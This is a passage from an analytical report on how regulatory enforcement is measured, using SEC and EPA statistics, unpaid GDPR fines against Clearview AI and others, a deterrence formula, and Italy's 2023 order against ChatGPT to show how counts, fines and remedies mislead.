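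The SEC's best argument is that it has turned towards fraud cases, which often take two years or more to produce results. This would explain a temporary dip, including the further fall to 348 actions in fiscal 2026 that EconoTimes reported in *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). If the argument is right, the number of fraud cases should recover in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If it doesn't, the argument will look much weaker. For now, the evidence supports Better Markets on the direction of the change and the SEC on the unreliability of the totals used to measure it. Neither side's figures show whether more frauds are going unpunished.

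Even the count for 2026 varies by source. Brattle estimated 308 enforcement actions, 40 fewer than the SEC's own figure of 348. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reported a 22% fall from the previous year, but a fall from 456 to 348 is 24%. These figures differ even though the category is well established and the SEC has published statistics since the 1930s.

### Warnings that nobody records

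An authority that brings fewer formal cases may have given up on enforcement, or it may have started sending warning letters instead. Its records should show which. In August 2018 the EPA's enforcement office announced that it would use more informal action and more compliance assistance, such as training for the firms it regulates. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (2020) found that the office did not consistently record either. The office had not asked its regional offices for data on compliance assistance since 2012. Until September 2019 it had no common definition of an informal action, so its programmes recorded different things.

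The EPA therefore could not show that it had carried out its own strategy. Its supporters and critics could disagree about whether any fall in formal cases meant that a gentler method was working or that the agency was retreating from enforcement, and they had no data to settle the question. The EPA agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect the missing information. A count of letters would have shown whether the EPA was sending them, though not whether firms obeyed them.

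Counts of formal cases leave out informal dialogue, which matters for AI because the EU's AI Office began with a year of it. If formal cases later replace dialogue, the count will rise from zero even if companies face no more pressure. A regulator could guard against this misreading by publishing the number and results of its dialogues, without naming the companies.

### Choosing the year to compare

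In March 2026 the EPA described its results for fiscal 2025 as its strongest in years. Stoll and Fredrickson belong to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a research group that tracks the agency and has criticised its recent record. They raised two objections in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* (2026). The EPA credited the whole year to the Trump administration, although 112 days of it had passed before the president's first full day in office. It also compared the year with unusually weak ones. Enforcement had fallen sharply from 2017 and never fully recovered, so even a modest result could look like a success.

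Their group avoided both problems by using the EPA's raw data for 21 January to 30 November in each of the past twenty years. On 7 of its 24 measures, 2025 was the weakest year, and on another 7 it was the second weakest. The EPA opened and closed more administrative cases than the year before, but with much lighter penalties. It opened and closed fewer civil court cases, which involve the most serious offenders. Inspections for toxic substances fell by 36%.

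The new window is fairer than the fiscal year for inspections and newly opened cases, because the people in office decide on those. It works less well for closed cases. Stoll and Fredrickson themselves note that 87% of the air pollution cases closed in fiscal 2025 began under the previous administration. If the new leaders deserve little credit for closing those cases, they also deserve only part of the blame for a low number of closed court cases, because that number depends partly on how many cases their predecessors opened. The same problem weakens the reply that Barack Obama's first year, 2009, was one of the best for closed court cases, since many of those cases must have started under George W. Bush.

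So the EPA could truthfully report that some case counts had risen since the previous year, while its critics could truthfully report a decline over twenty years. The longer comparison is more informative here because a single weak year affects it less. The EPA's own *Identified Limitations with Analyzing Annual Result Data and Charts* (2022) describes the agency's annual charts as illustrations of general trends and acknowledges limitations in some of them.

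### What counts as an AI case

Counts of AI cases have all these problems, and there is also no agreed definition of an AI case. At least five kinds of proceeding could qualify.

Some cases concern false claims about AI. In fiscal 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million through misleading statements about the company's use of AI. Others apply older laws to what an AI system does. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used general consumer protection law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A narrower category is cases brought under laws written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act. American states also bring cases, as Texas did in 2024 over a company's claims about the accuracy of its medical AI. Private parties sue AI companies too, often over copyright. These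 suits may change how companies behave, but they aren't enforcement by an authority.

Two official lists show how much the definition matters. In September 2024 the FTC announced "Operation AI Comply", a group of five cases. Three involved schemes that promised buyers easy income from online shops supposedly powered by AI. The other two concerned DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The SEC's list, in the emerging technologies section of its 2025 release, has three cases: Nate and two about crypto assets.

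| What counts as an AI case | FTC list | SEC list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case on the list | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cases that involve AI | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cases about what an AI product does, not what its seller claimed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cases under a law written for AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total therefore runs from eight to zero, although nobody disputes any fact about the cases.

Neither list is complete. The FTC brought the Rite Aid case before its operation and other AI cases afterwards, so its total is more than five. The SEC's list leaves out at least two cases about false AI claims from the same fiscal year, both brought before the change of leadership. One was against the investment firm Rimar Capital in October 2024, and the other was against the restaurant technology company Presto Automation in January 2025. A tracker that relied on the release would count one AI case for the year,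 but anyone searching the SEC's filings would find at least three.

Trackers also have to decide how to count duplicates and reversals. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against Nate's founder over the same conduct, which is one case if trackers count offenders and two if they count proceedings. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the only entry in the table about what an AI product does. The order still appears in a list of announced actions, but not in a list of orders in force.

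Which cases to count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI legislation is enforced should count only cases under that legislation. The US federal government will then score close to zero whatever it does, because it has no general AI statute and relies on older laws. Cases under those older laws should be included if the question is whether AI companies face legal consequences for harming people. There is less reason to include the schemes about online shops, because their victims lost money to a false promise of income and the offence would have been much the same if the sellers had never mentioned AI.

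Goodhart's law may apply here too. An agency that wants to appear active on AI can put the term in the title of an ordinary fraud case, and take it out again when the fashion changes. The best protection is to publish each case separately, with the law, the authority and the alleged conduct. Velikonja could recount the SEC's actions only because the agency had listed each one.

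## Fines announced and fines paid

Counting cases gives a missed filing the same weight as a billion-dollar fraud. Adding up the fines should give worse breaches more weight, since authorities generally demand more money for them. But one breach can produce several different sums over the years, and news reports tend to call each of them "the fine".

### Five sums for one breach

Suppose the regulator catches Tarn, the imaginary chatbot maker, selling an untested version. Tarn has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, and the law allows fines of up to 3% of turnover.

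| Sum | Tarn's case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | €60 million | The statute and Tarn's accounts |
| Fine proposed | €20 million | The regulator's draft, which Tarn may still answer |
| Fine ordered | €12 million | The regulator's decision |
| Fine left after appeal | €8 million | The court's judgment |
| Fine paid | €3 million | Tarn's bank, before Tarn went bankrupt |

The announced penalty is the sum that an authority or court orders, here €12 million. The collected penalty is the part that the offender has paid, here €3 million. A reporter could truthfully write that Tarn faces a fine of up to €60 million, the legal maximum, but a researcher who copied that number into a table of AI fines would overstate the amount paid by a factor of twenty. The legal maximum is also the weakest evidence of enforcement, because it would be the same if the regulator had never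 investigated Tarn.

Some orders never require the offender to pay the full sum. American agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission in particular, often settle with defendants who have already spent the money they took. The agency obtains a judgment for the whole loss and then suspends most of it. If a seller took $20 million from customers and has $1 million left, the seller pays the $1 million and owes the rest only if it lied about its assets. This is useful because the judgment records the size of the harm and gives the agency leverage over a defendant who has hidden money. But a list of judgments will include the full $20 million, and the suspended $19 million will not appear in any list of unpaid debts, because the seller doesn't owe it.

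### The SEC's $17.9 billion

The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in monetary orders in fiscal 2025, when its case count was the lowest in at least twenty years. The total is made up of civil penalties, disgorgement (money that offenders gained through the breach and must give up) and interest. Most of it came from one lawsuit over an $8 billion Ponzi scheme run by the financier Robert Allen Stanford. The breakdown below comes from the SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) and the release itself, reprinted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC rounded its figures, so they don't add up exactly.

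| | Penalties | Disgorgement and interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, fiscal 2025 | $7.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Stanford litigation | $5.9 billion | $9.0 billion | $14.9 billion |
| All other orders | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Other orders after deductions | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

The deductions in the last line came to $363 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. Most of that was disgorgement that a court had "deemed satisfied" because an order in another proceeding, such as a forfeiture in a criminal trial, already covered the same money. Leaving it out avoids double counting. The remainder seems to be $71 million in penalties from the disputed cases about employees' messages. Removing those penalties is a policy judgment rather than a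 correction for double counting, although the total rounds to $2.7 billion either way.

Very little of the Stanford money was a new demand for payment. The SEC sued in February 2009, and the court entered final judgments in January 2025 (SEC, 2025). Stanford and two of the companies jointly owed $6.76 billion in disgorgement. The court deemed Stanford's share satisfied by the criminal forfeiture orders, and the companies' share satisfied by whatever a receiver (an official who gathers the remaining assets for the victims) collects. Another company owed $2.2 billion on the same terms as the first two. Only James Davis and Gilberto Lopez owed disgorgement that neither arrangement covered, about $16 million between them, or less than 0.2% of the $9 billion in disgorgement. Stanford personally owed the $5.9 billion penalty, and it's hard to see how he could pay it after forfeiting the proceeds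 of the fraud.

The SEC disclosed all this, and said that its earlier annual statistics had not separated out the "deemed satisfied" sums. The 2025 figures are therefore less misleading, but harder to compare with older ones. The raw total of money ordered more than doubled from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024, whereas the adjusted total for 2025 was $2.7 billion, less than the 2024 total. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, put the fall at about 33%. But $2.7 billion is 33% of the 2024 total in their own table, so the fall would be 67% unless they also adjusted the 2024 total. The true fall is probably smaller than 67%, because the 2024 total still includes the kind of sums the SEC removed from 2025.

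An exceptional case also distorts the comparison with the following year. EconoTimes reported $1.095 billion in orders for fiscal 2026, a fall of 94% from $17.9 billion or 59% from $2.7 billion. Even the 59% figure is correct only if the SEC calculated both totals the same way.

The release gives no figure for money collected, but it reports that the SEC returned about $262 million to harmed investors during the year, which the law firm Cooley (2026) calculates is 24% less than the year before. The amount returned is 1.5% of the headline total and about 10% of the adjusted one. Neither percentage is a recovery rate, because much of the money that reached investors in 2025 must have come from orders made in earlier years, some penalties never go to investors, and Stanford's victims depend on the receiver. The $262 million is still the most useful number in the release for judging compensation,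 because it is money that victims received.

Even a proper collection rate would depend on whom the agency pursued. Between fiscal 2022 and early fiscal 2025, the SEC imposed $2.3 billion in penalties for failures to keep records of employees' messages, all in settlements with financial firms, which can usually pay. Someone who runs a Ponzi scheme has usually spent the money by the time the SEC brings a case. An agency that moved from record-keeping cases to fraud would collect a smaller share of what it ordered, even if it worked just as hard and protected investors better. If Congress made the collection rate a target, the SEC would have a reason to favor record-keeping cases over fraud.

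### Judgments that nobody expected to collect

*Environmental Enforcement* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's penalties from fiscal 1998 to 2007. It found that the EPA presented the sums ordered as accomplishments without reporting how much the Treasury had received. The EPA defended this practice when the GAO objected.

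Three of the largest penalties, totalling $227.2 million in 2008 dollars, were default judgments. The defendants did not contest the cases, and the courts awarded the statutory maximum, as the government had asked. The EPA did not expect the government to collect this money. The three judgments made up a tenth of all penalties in the decade and a third of those in fiscal 2004 to 2006, when the courts issued them.

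Annual penalties, adjusted for inflation, fell from $240.6 million to $137.7 million over the period. The downward trend was clearly significant when default judgments were excluded, but only marginally significant when they were included. GAO warned that choosing different years could remove the trend, since penalties had risen from 1974 until the late 1990s.

The EPA's own reports did not adjust for inflation, which made older penalties look smaller than they were. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, an agency that reports the same total for nine years has cut its penalties by a fifth in real terms. But the EPA also made its record look worse by leaving out the share of penalties that went to state governments. In 1999 a maker of diesel engines agreed to pay $25 million, of which California received $6.25 million, and the EPA counted only the other $18.75 million. GAO found similar weaknesses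 in the figures for the clean-up that polluters had promised.

The EPA accepted five of GAO's six recommendations but promised only to consider the sixth, which was to publish collected penalties. One reason was that the EPA's finance office collects some penalties and the Justice Department's local offices collect others, so the amount paid isn't known until long after the announcement. The other was that the EPA's enforcement office believed publishing assessed penalties alone would deter polluters more.

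That may be true of polluters who take the announced figure at face value. But Congress can't judge an agency's performance from a number the agency chose for its effect on polluters. The omission also may not fool large companies, whose lawyers can find out what usually happens to a default judgment more easily than the public can.

### Ireland's unpaid €4 billion

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission decides many of the EU's largest privacy cases. *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected* (TheStory.ie, January 2026) reported the fines the commission had imposed and the amount it had collected, using figures released under freedom of information law.

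| Year of fine | Ordered | Paid by January 2026 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 10% |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million | about 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | over €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |
| Total | €4.04 billion | about €20 million | 0.5% |

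In September 2026 the commission fined Google €403 million, as Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported. By then it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission cannot legally collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and if the company appeals, the commission has to wait for the result. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that most of the cases were under appeal and that many depended on a dispute about WhatsApp at the EU's highest court. The commission said it considered none of the fines uncollectable. The 99.5% of Irish fines that remain unpaid therefore include those awaiting a court decision as well as any that companies are refusing to pay.

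A ratio like this can be very low even if every company pays. Suppose an authority orders €100 million in fines in its first year and doubles the amount each year, and every company pays in full exactly four years after its fine. By the end of the sixth year, the authority has ordered €6.3 billion and collected €300 million, which is less than 5%. The ratio is low because most of the total comes from recent fines that companies have yet to pay.

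Delay is a less convincing explanation for why the oldest Irish fines remain largely unpaid. Those from 2020 were small, and more than 90% of the money was still unpaid five years later. It is unclear from the published totals whether this is because the courts are slow, the commission has not asked a court to confirm the fines, or the companies have defaulted.

A better measure tracks each year's fines separately and records their status after a fixed time. In this invented example, two authorities each imposed €200 million in fines in the same year, and the table shows the status of those fines five years later.

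| After five years | First authority | Second authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or cut on appeal | €40 million | €0 |
| Still under appeal | €140 million | €20 million |
| Final and paid | €20 million | €20 million |
| Final and unpaid | €0 | €160 million |

Both authorities have collected 10% of what they announced. But companies have paid the first authority everything that is due, and its problem is slow courts, or perhaps weak decisions, since judges have already cancelled €40 million. The second authority has won nearly all its cases and received 11% of the money that companies now owe. The calculation is simple:

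collection rate = paid ÷ (ordered − cut on appeal − still under appeal)

By its own account, the Irish commission resembles the first authority. It could show this by publishing these four lines for each year's fines, without naming any company whose case is confidential.

Delay weakens a fine, even if every company pays in the end. For a company that can earn 5% a year on its money, paying a €100 million fine five years late is like paying about €78 million on time, unless the court adds interest. In the meantime, the company may keep doing what the regulator fined it for.

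### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a search engine for the photographs. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where the pictures appeared. Privacy groups filed complaints in five European countries in 2021, and five data protection authorities later fined the company.

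| Country | Sum ordered | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Under appeal |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | Unpaid |
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million | October 2022 | Unpaid |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | €5.2 million | April 2023 | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 | Unpaid |

Clearview's fines in the EU total €95.7 million, and the Dutch authority can add as much as €5.1 million if the company keeps disobeying it. Austria's authority found that Clearview had broken the law but did not fine it. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by two newsrooms, found in April of that year that Clearview had paid nothing. In October the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview was still ignoring the EU authorities and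 had challenged none of their decisions. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* noted that the Dutch fine can no longer be appealed because the company never objected to it. These fines, unlike most of the Irish ones, are therefore debts in default.

Collection failed at the first step, delivering the decision. The Greek authority sent its notice through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. Solomon obtained a consular document recording that no representative came to receive it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, said in 2025 that he was working with the Federal Trade Commission to notify the company formally, after which an American judge might order it to comply (Biometric Update, *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview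 AI*, 2025). This may be optimistic. A 2021 study for the EU's data protection board, cited by Solomon, warned that many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative fines as binding, and no treaty obliges the United States to enforce these. Clearview also has no known offices or assets in the EU that an authority could seize.

Clearview says the fines are unlawful. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company has no place of business or customers in the EU, so the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, does not apply to it. The authorities reply that the law covers any company that monitors people in Europe, wherever the company is based.

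The claimed size of Clearview's database grew as the fines accumulated. In 2021 the company claimed to have more than 3 billion facial images, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. By October 2025 it claimed more than 60 billion. These totals are worldwide, so they do not show how many Europeans were added after the authorities prohibited it. But the Italian data was still on Clearview's servers in 2025, and its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal anyone's nationality. The company has been selling to the US government, including the immigration enforcement agency. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was also using it for missing-person investigations.

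Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview appealed. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, as described in 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 but left the lower tribunal to decide whether the £7.5 million fine should stand, according to the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

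Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out the company's arguments as its opponents summarised them. Clearview denies that it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, and that its work is closely enough related to any monitoring its customers do. It also argues that services to foreign states fall outside the law altogether. In early December the parties were still waiting for a judgment. If Clearview loses, it can still contest the fine itself, so more than four years after the announcement nobody knows how much of the £7.5 million it will have to pay.

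The authorities have also looked for people and organisations they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and could bring large penalties, and began to examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint asking Austrian prosecutors to act. If they do, the company's managers could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe.

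### When an unpaid fine deters

A fine deters a company that expects to lose more from breaking the rule than it gains. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in the 1960s, and a simple version for regulators has four factors:

expected fine = chance of detection × chance the fine survives appeal × share paid × fine ordered

Detection here includes the authority's decision to act on what it finds. Suppose Tarn could skip its safety tests and gain €2 million from lower costs and an earlier release.

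| Situation | Detection | Survival | Share paid | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 60% | 80% | €20 million | €2.4 million |
| Collection gets worse | 25% | 60% | 50% | €20 million | €1.5 million |
| Fine doubles, collection stays poor | 25% | 60% | 50% | €40 million | €3.0 million |
| Tarn is certain to be caught but is out of reach | 100% | 100% | 0% | €40 million | €0 |

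At the starting point, skipping the tests costs Tarn more than it gains. When the share paid drops to 50%, skipping them becomes profitable, although the announced fine is the same. Doubling the fine makes skipping them unprofitable again in the table, which treats the four factors as independent. But a bigger fine also gives Tarn more reason to appeal, and it may exceed what Tarn has. If Tarn can never pay more than €10 million, the share paid falls from 50% to 25% when the fine doubles, and the expected fine stays at €1.5 million. Raising the maximum penalty therefore cannot deter a company that has no money or keeps all of it abroad.

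By the same formula, a fine that only cancels the gain from a breach is too small to deter it. If Tarn had a 25% chance of being caught and the fine equalled the €2 million it gained by skipping the tests, its expected fine would be €500,000, so it would still skip them. According to GAO, the EPA sets penalties to remove the economic benefit of the breach and to reflect the gravity of the harm. The gravity part has to make up for the breaches that nobody detects.

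Hardly anyone knows the chance of detection, so the formula can't produce a reliable number for a real company. It is more useful for showing what an announcement leaves out, since an authority that publishes only the fine ordered has given only one of the four factors.

On this formula, Clearview's EU fines deter nothing, because the share paid is zero. The Greek authority would disagree. It considered a reprimand, then chose the maximum fine to signal how serious the breach was. "It's the strategy of name and shame," a Greek official told Solomon. "We don't expect to get the payment." To allow for the damage that publicity can do, the formula needs another term for losses other than the fine:

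expected loss = chance of detection × (chance the fine survives × share paid × fine ordered + other losses)

Clearview's other losses are probably real but limited. A European police force can hardly buy a service that its country's regulator has declared illegal, and the company says it has no customers in the EU. But according to Biometric Update it had never fully launched there, so it may have had little business to lose. Its main customers, American agencies, have kept buying despite the European decisions. Those decisions don't seem to have deterred competitors much either. Solomon describes a growing market of cheap face-search services, including PimEyes, which it says sells searches to the public and is thought to be registered in Belize. PimEyes denies that it processes biometric data.

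Any deterrent effect may have come from the finding of illegality rather than the fine. Austria offers a rough comparison because it found a breach but imposed no fine. If the size of the fine mattered, one might expect Clearview to be more willing to sell in Austria than in Greece, but the company says it sells in neither. This is weak evidence, since Clearview may treat the EU as a single market, and other countries' fines may have discouraged it from selling in Austria too.

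The British case suggests that Clearview fears deletion orders more than fines. It ignored nearly €100 million in EU fines but has spent years in the British courts fighting the regulator, which fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported Clearview's argument that a deletion order could end its business. No company would say that about a £7.5 million fine it could simply decline to pay. EU authorities also ordered deletion, however, so this doesn't explain why Clearview fought only in Britain.

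Reputation should matter more to companies that sell to the European public, such as Google or Meta. They also have European offices and revenue that an authority can reach, so they have reason to expect to pay if they lose in court. Their long appeals fit that expectation, because a company that could safely ignore a fine would have less reason to pay lawyers to overturn it. Public embarrassment and the prospect of payment therefore tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much the embarrassment deters by itself.

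Fines under the AI Act will probably divide in the same way, even though the Commission could announce the same €15 million fine against two very different developers. A model maker with European subsidiaries and customers would be in a similar position to Google in Ireland, with years of appeals and a large sum at stake. A developer that only posts its model online for anyone to download, from a country where it keeps all its assets, would be closer to Clearview.

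## Remedies ordered and remedies carried out

A company can pay its whole fine and keep breaking the rule. To find out whether it stopped, we have to look at remediation, which means correcting the breach, for example by changing or withdrawing a product, deleting data or compensating victims. News reports often treat a remedy as finished as soon as an authority orders it, but the order only requires the company to act.

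Suppose the regulator orders Tarn, the imaginary chatbot maker, to add a filter against dangerous dosage advice. A month later Tarn writes that the filter is running, but the only evidence is the word of a company that wants the case closed. A university laboratory then verifies the remedy by putting a hundred dosage questions to the chatbot and getting no dangerous answers. The following spring Tarn releases a new version without the filter, because the filter made the chatbot slow. A database with a single column for "remedy imposed" would show the same entry at every stage, and would show it even if Tarn had never built the filter.

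### The EPA's forecasts

The EPA relied on promised remedies as evidence of success long before anyone regulated chatbots. GAO's 2008 report, which faulted the agency's penalty figures, also examined two measures the EPA wanted considered alongside penalties. One was the value of "injunctive relief", the money violators would have to spend to comply. The other was the pounds of pollution they would cut or treat as a result. The EPA's strategy was to bring fewer cases with a higher impact, which these measures were meant to capture.

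| Measure (money in 2008 dollars) | Earliest year compared | Fiscal 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties ordered | $240.6 million (1998) | $137.7 million | −43% |
| Corrective investment | $4.4 billion (1999) | $10.9 billion | +148% |
| Pollution to be cut or treated | 714 million pounds (2000) | 890 million pounds | +25% |

Enforcement was fading if judged by penalties, but corrective investment had more than doubled. The two trends are compatible if the EPA accepted smaller fines in return for bigger clean-ups, which may be better for people who live near a power station. But the figures for investment and pollution cuts were forecasts. The EPA counted them in the year of the settlement, although companies would carry them out later. Its reports generally did not make this clear.

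Some of the forecasts also had a weak basis. The EPA's technical staff relied on their professional judgment, without agency guidance, and used the alleged violators' estimates when these were available. The EPA valued the corrective investment at $4.6 billion in its largest settlement up to then, which covered several coal-fired plants. Officials told GAO that they had based this figure on their experts' advice and mainly on a three-page document from the company. The EPA replied that it had also used planning documents for the pollution controls, statements made in the litigation and transcripts from the settlement talks. These sources gave the estimate a better basis, but much of the information probably still came from the company. The $4.6 billion was equivalent to 42% of the national total for 2007, so one bad estimate could noticeably change the EPA's results.

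It isn't obvious whether a company's cost estimate will be too high or too low. During negotiations, a company has a reason to exaggerate the cost of new equipment so that the government asks for less. After they settle, a high figure suits both sides, because the agency can announce a large result and the company can announce a large commitment.

Counting a promise as an achievement overstates the result whenever a company complies late, partly or not at all. The pollution figure also left out real reductions, because it covered only one year, at the expected time of full compliance, and excluded all later years and any partial cuts before then. Suppose a plant settles its case, cuts 4 million pounds in each of the two years while it installs equipment, and then cuts 10 million pounds a year for twenty years. The EPA would report 10 million pounds, but the true total would be 208 million.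 If the plant never installed the equipment, the EPA would still report 10 million, when the true total was zero. The agency said it chose a single year to avoid overstating its results, but counting one year doesn't prevent overstatement if nobody checks whether the cut happened.

Pounds are also a poor measure of harm, because a few pounds of mercury can do more damage than a much larger quantity of another pollutant. The EPA acknowledged this problem. The total could also jump from one year to the next. Esworthy (2008), in *Federal Pollution Control Laws*, reported an EPA estimate of 3.9 billion pounds for fiscal 2008, more than four times the 2007 figure. A few very large settlements probably explain most of the increase, rather than a fourfold improvement in the EPA's effectiveness. Corrective investment, defined slightly differently, rose by only about 8%.

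The EPA agreed to state more clearly that both measures were forecasts. In its six recommendations, GAO did not ask the EPA to compare the forecasts with what companies had done.

### What would prove an AI remedy

Because AI companies replace their models so often, a remedy can become irrelevant before anyone checks it.

| Remedy | Evidence that the company carried it out | How a new model can make it moot |
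|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a product | Outsiders try to use it through the app, the developer interface and resellers, and fail | The company sells the same abilities under another name |
| Changing a model or its filters | An outsider repeats the tests that exposed the fault, on the version customers use | The next version lacks the change |
| Deleting data, or models trained on it | An inspector examines storage, backups and training records | The company has already trained a successor on the same data, or on the old model's answers |
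| An audit | The full report, the auditor's terms of access and a list of the faults corrected | The audit covers a version that nobody uses any more |
| A ban on a use | Spot checks where the use took place, and purchase records | The company buys the same function from a supplier whose system the ban doesn't mention |

An order to withdraw version 4 of a chatbot can become pointless once the company releases version 5, even if the company isn't trying to evade the order. Regulators can partly avoid this by ordering a result, such as that no version of the chatbot may give dangerous dosage advice, but somebody then has to repeat the test for every release.

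Withdrawal is usually the easiest remedy to verify, and deletion is usually the hardest because a company cannot easily show that no copies remain. But withdrawing a service has less effect when the developer has also published a model for anyone to download. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek effectively excluded the service from the Italian market. DeepSeek also publishes models that people can run on their own computers, and a ban on the company's service does not affect those copies.

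The result of a check also depends on its date. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on European adults' public posts. Someone checking that December would have found that Meta had stopped. By June 2025, Meta had resumed training, with clearer notices, easier ways to object and new technical safeguards. The Cross-Border Data Forum regards this as a success because the plan had changed so much. That is reasonable if the aim was to improve the training, but anyone who wanted to prevent it would call the remedy temporary.

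### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante was also concerned about how OpenAI had used personal data to train its models and about the lack of any check on users' ages.

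The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures as terms for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to complete the first seven by 30 April to get the ban suspended. The main measures are below, with OpenAI's replies as recorded in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

| Measure ordered | What OpenAI reported | Evidence of completion |
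|---|---|---|
| Explain to the public how training uses their data | A new privacy policy | Anyone could read it |
| Let people object to the use of their data | An online form and an email address | Anyone could try the form, but not see what happened to the data |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have the data erased | The same form, with research on correction continuing | Partial at best |
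| Ask users their age | New users enter a date of birth | Anyone could see it, and a child could lie |
| Start verifying ages by 30 September 2023 | A letter of 29 September naming an outside supplier, Yoti | A statement of intent |
| Run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May 2023 | A newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a proposed video | The Garante found that OpenAI had not complied |

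OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had dealt with the first seven measures, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. The Garante had obtained visible changes to a very popular product in about a month, without a fine.

Some accounts make the changes sound larger than they were. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with an age verification system within weeks, but in April OpenAI simply added a question about the user's age. OpenAI also told the Garante that users had been able to object to training since ChatGPT's launch by writing to customer support, and through an online form since February 2023. If so, the order improved and extended an existing option. The Garante accepted the new notices and the age question as mitigating factors when it set the fine, which is evidence beyond OpenAI's own word that these changes were made.

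The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. €9 million was for failures over the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the data breach. The remaining €5.68 million was for the information campaign. OpenAI had run it without first agreeing its contents with the Garante, which considered it too small and too short to reach the public. So 38% of the fine was for failing to carry out an earlier remedy. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

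OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. A year later the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost its jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only European establishment takes the lead in cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. But on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, because it had not yet made a final decision.

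The Garante had argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches, and that the breaches in this case were already complete. It had sent Ireland the continuing matters, including ChatGPT's false statements about people. The court rejected the distinction and did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026). A later article by PPC Land (2026) reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, think Ireland may have no power over conduct before February 2024 either. If so, no authority could now judge the launch. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court when the article appeared in June.

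The notices, the objection form and the age question came from Italy's 2023 order, which the court did not annul, and they had been part of the product for nearly three years by the time of the judgment. A table of fines paid would show zero for Italy's action, so the remedy was a better measure of enforcement here, though only for the parts of the service that users could see. OpenAI never properly ran either campaign, and none of the nine measures required it to delete the models it had already trained.

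### Deleting a model

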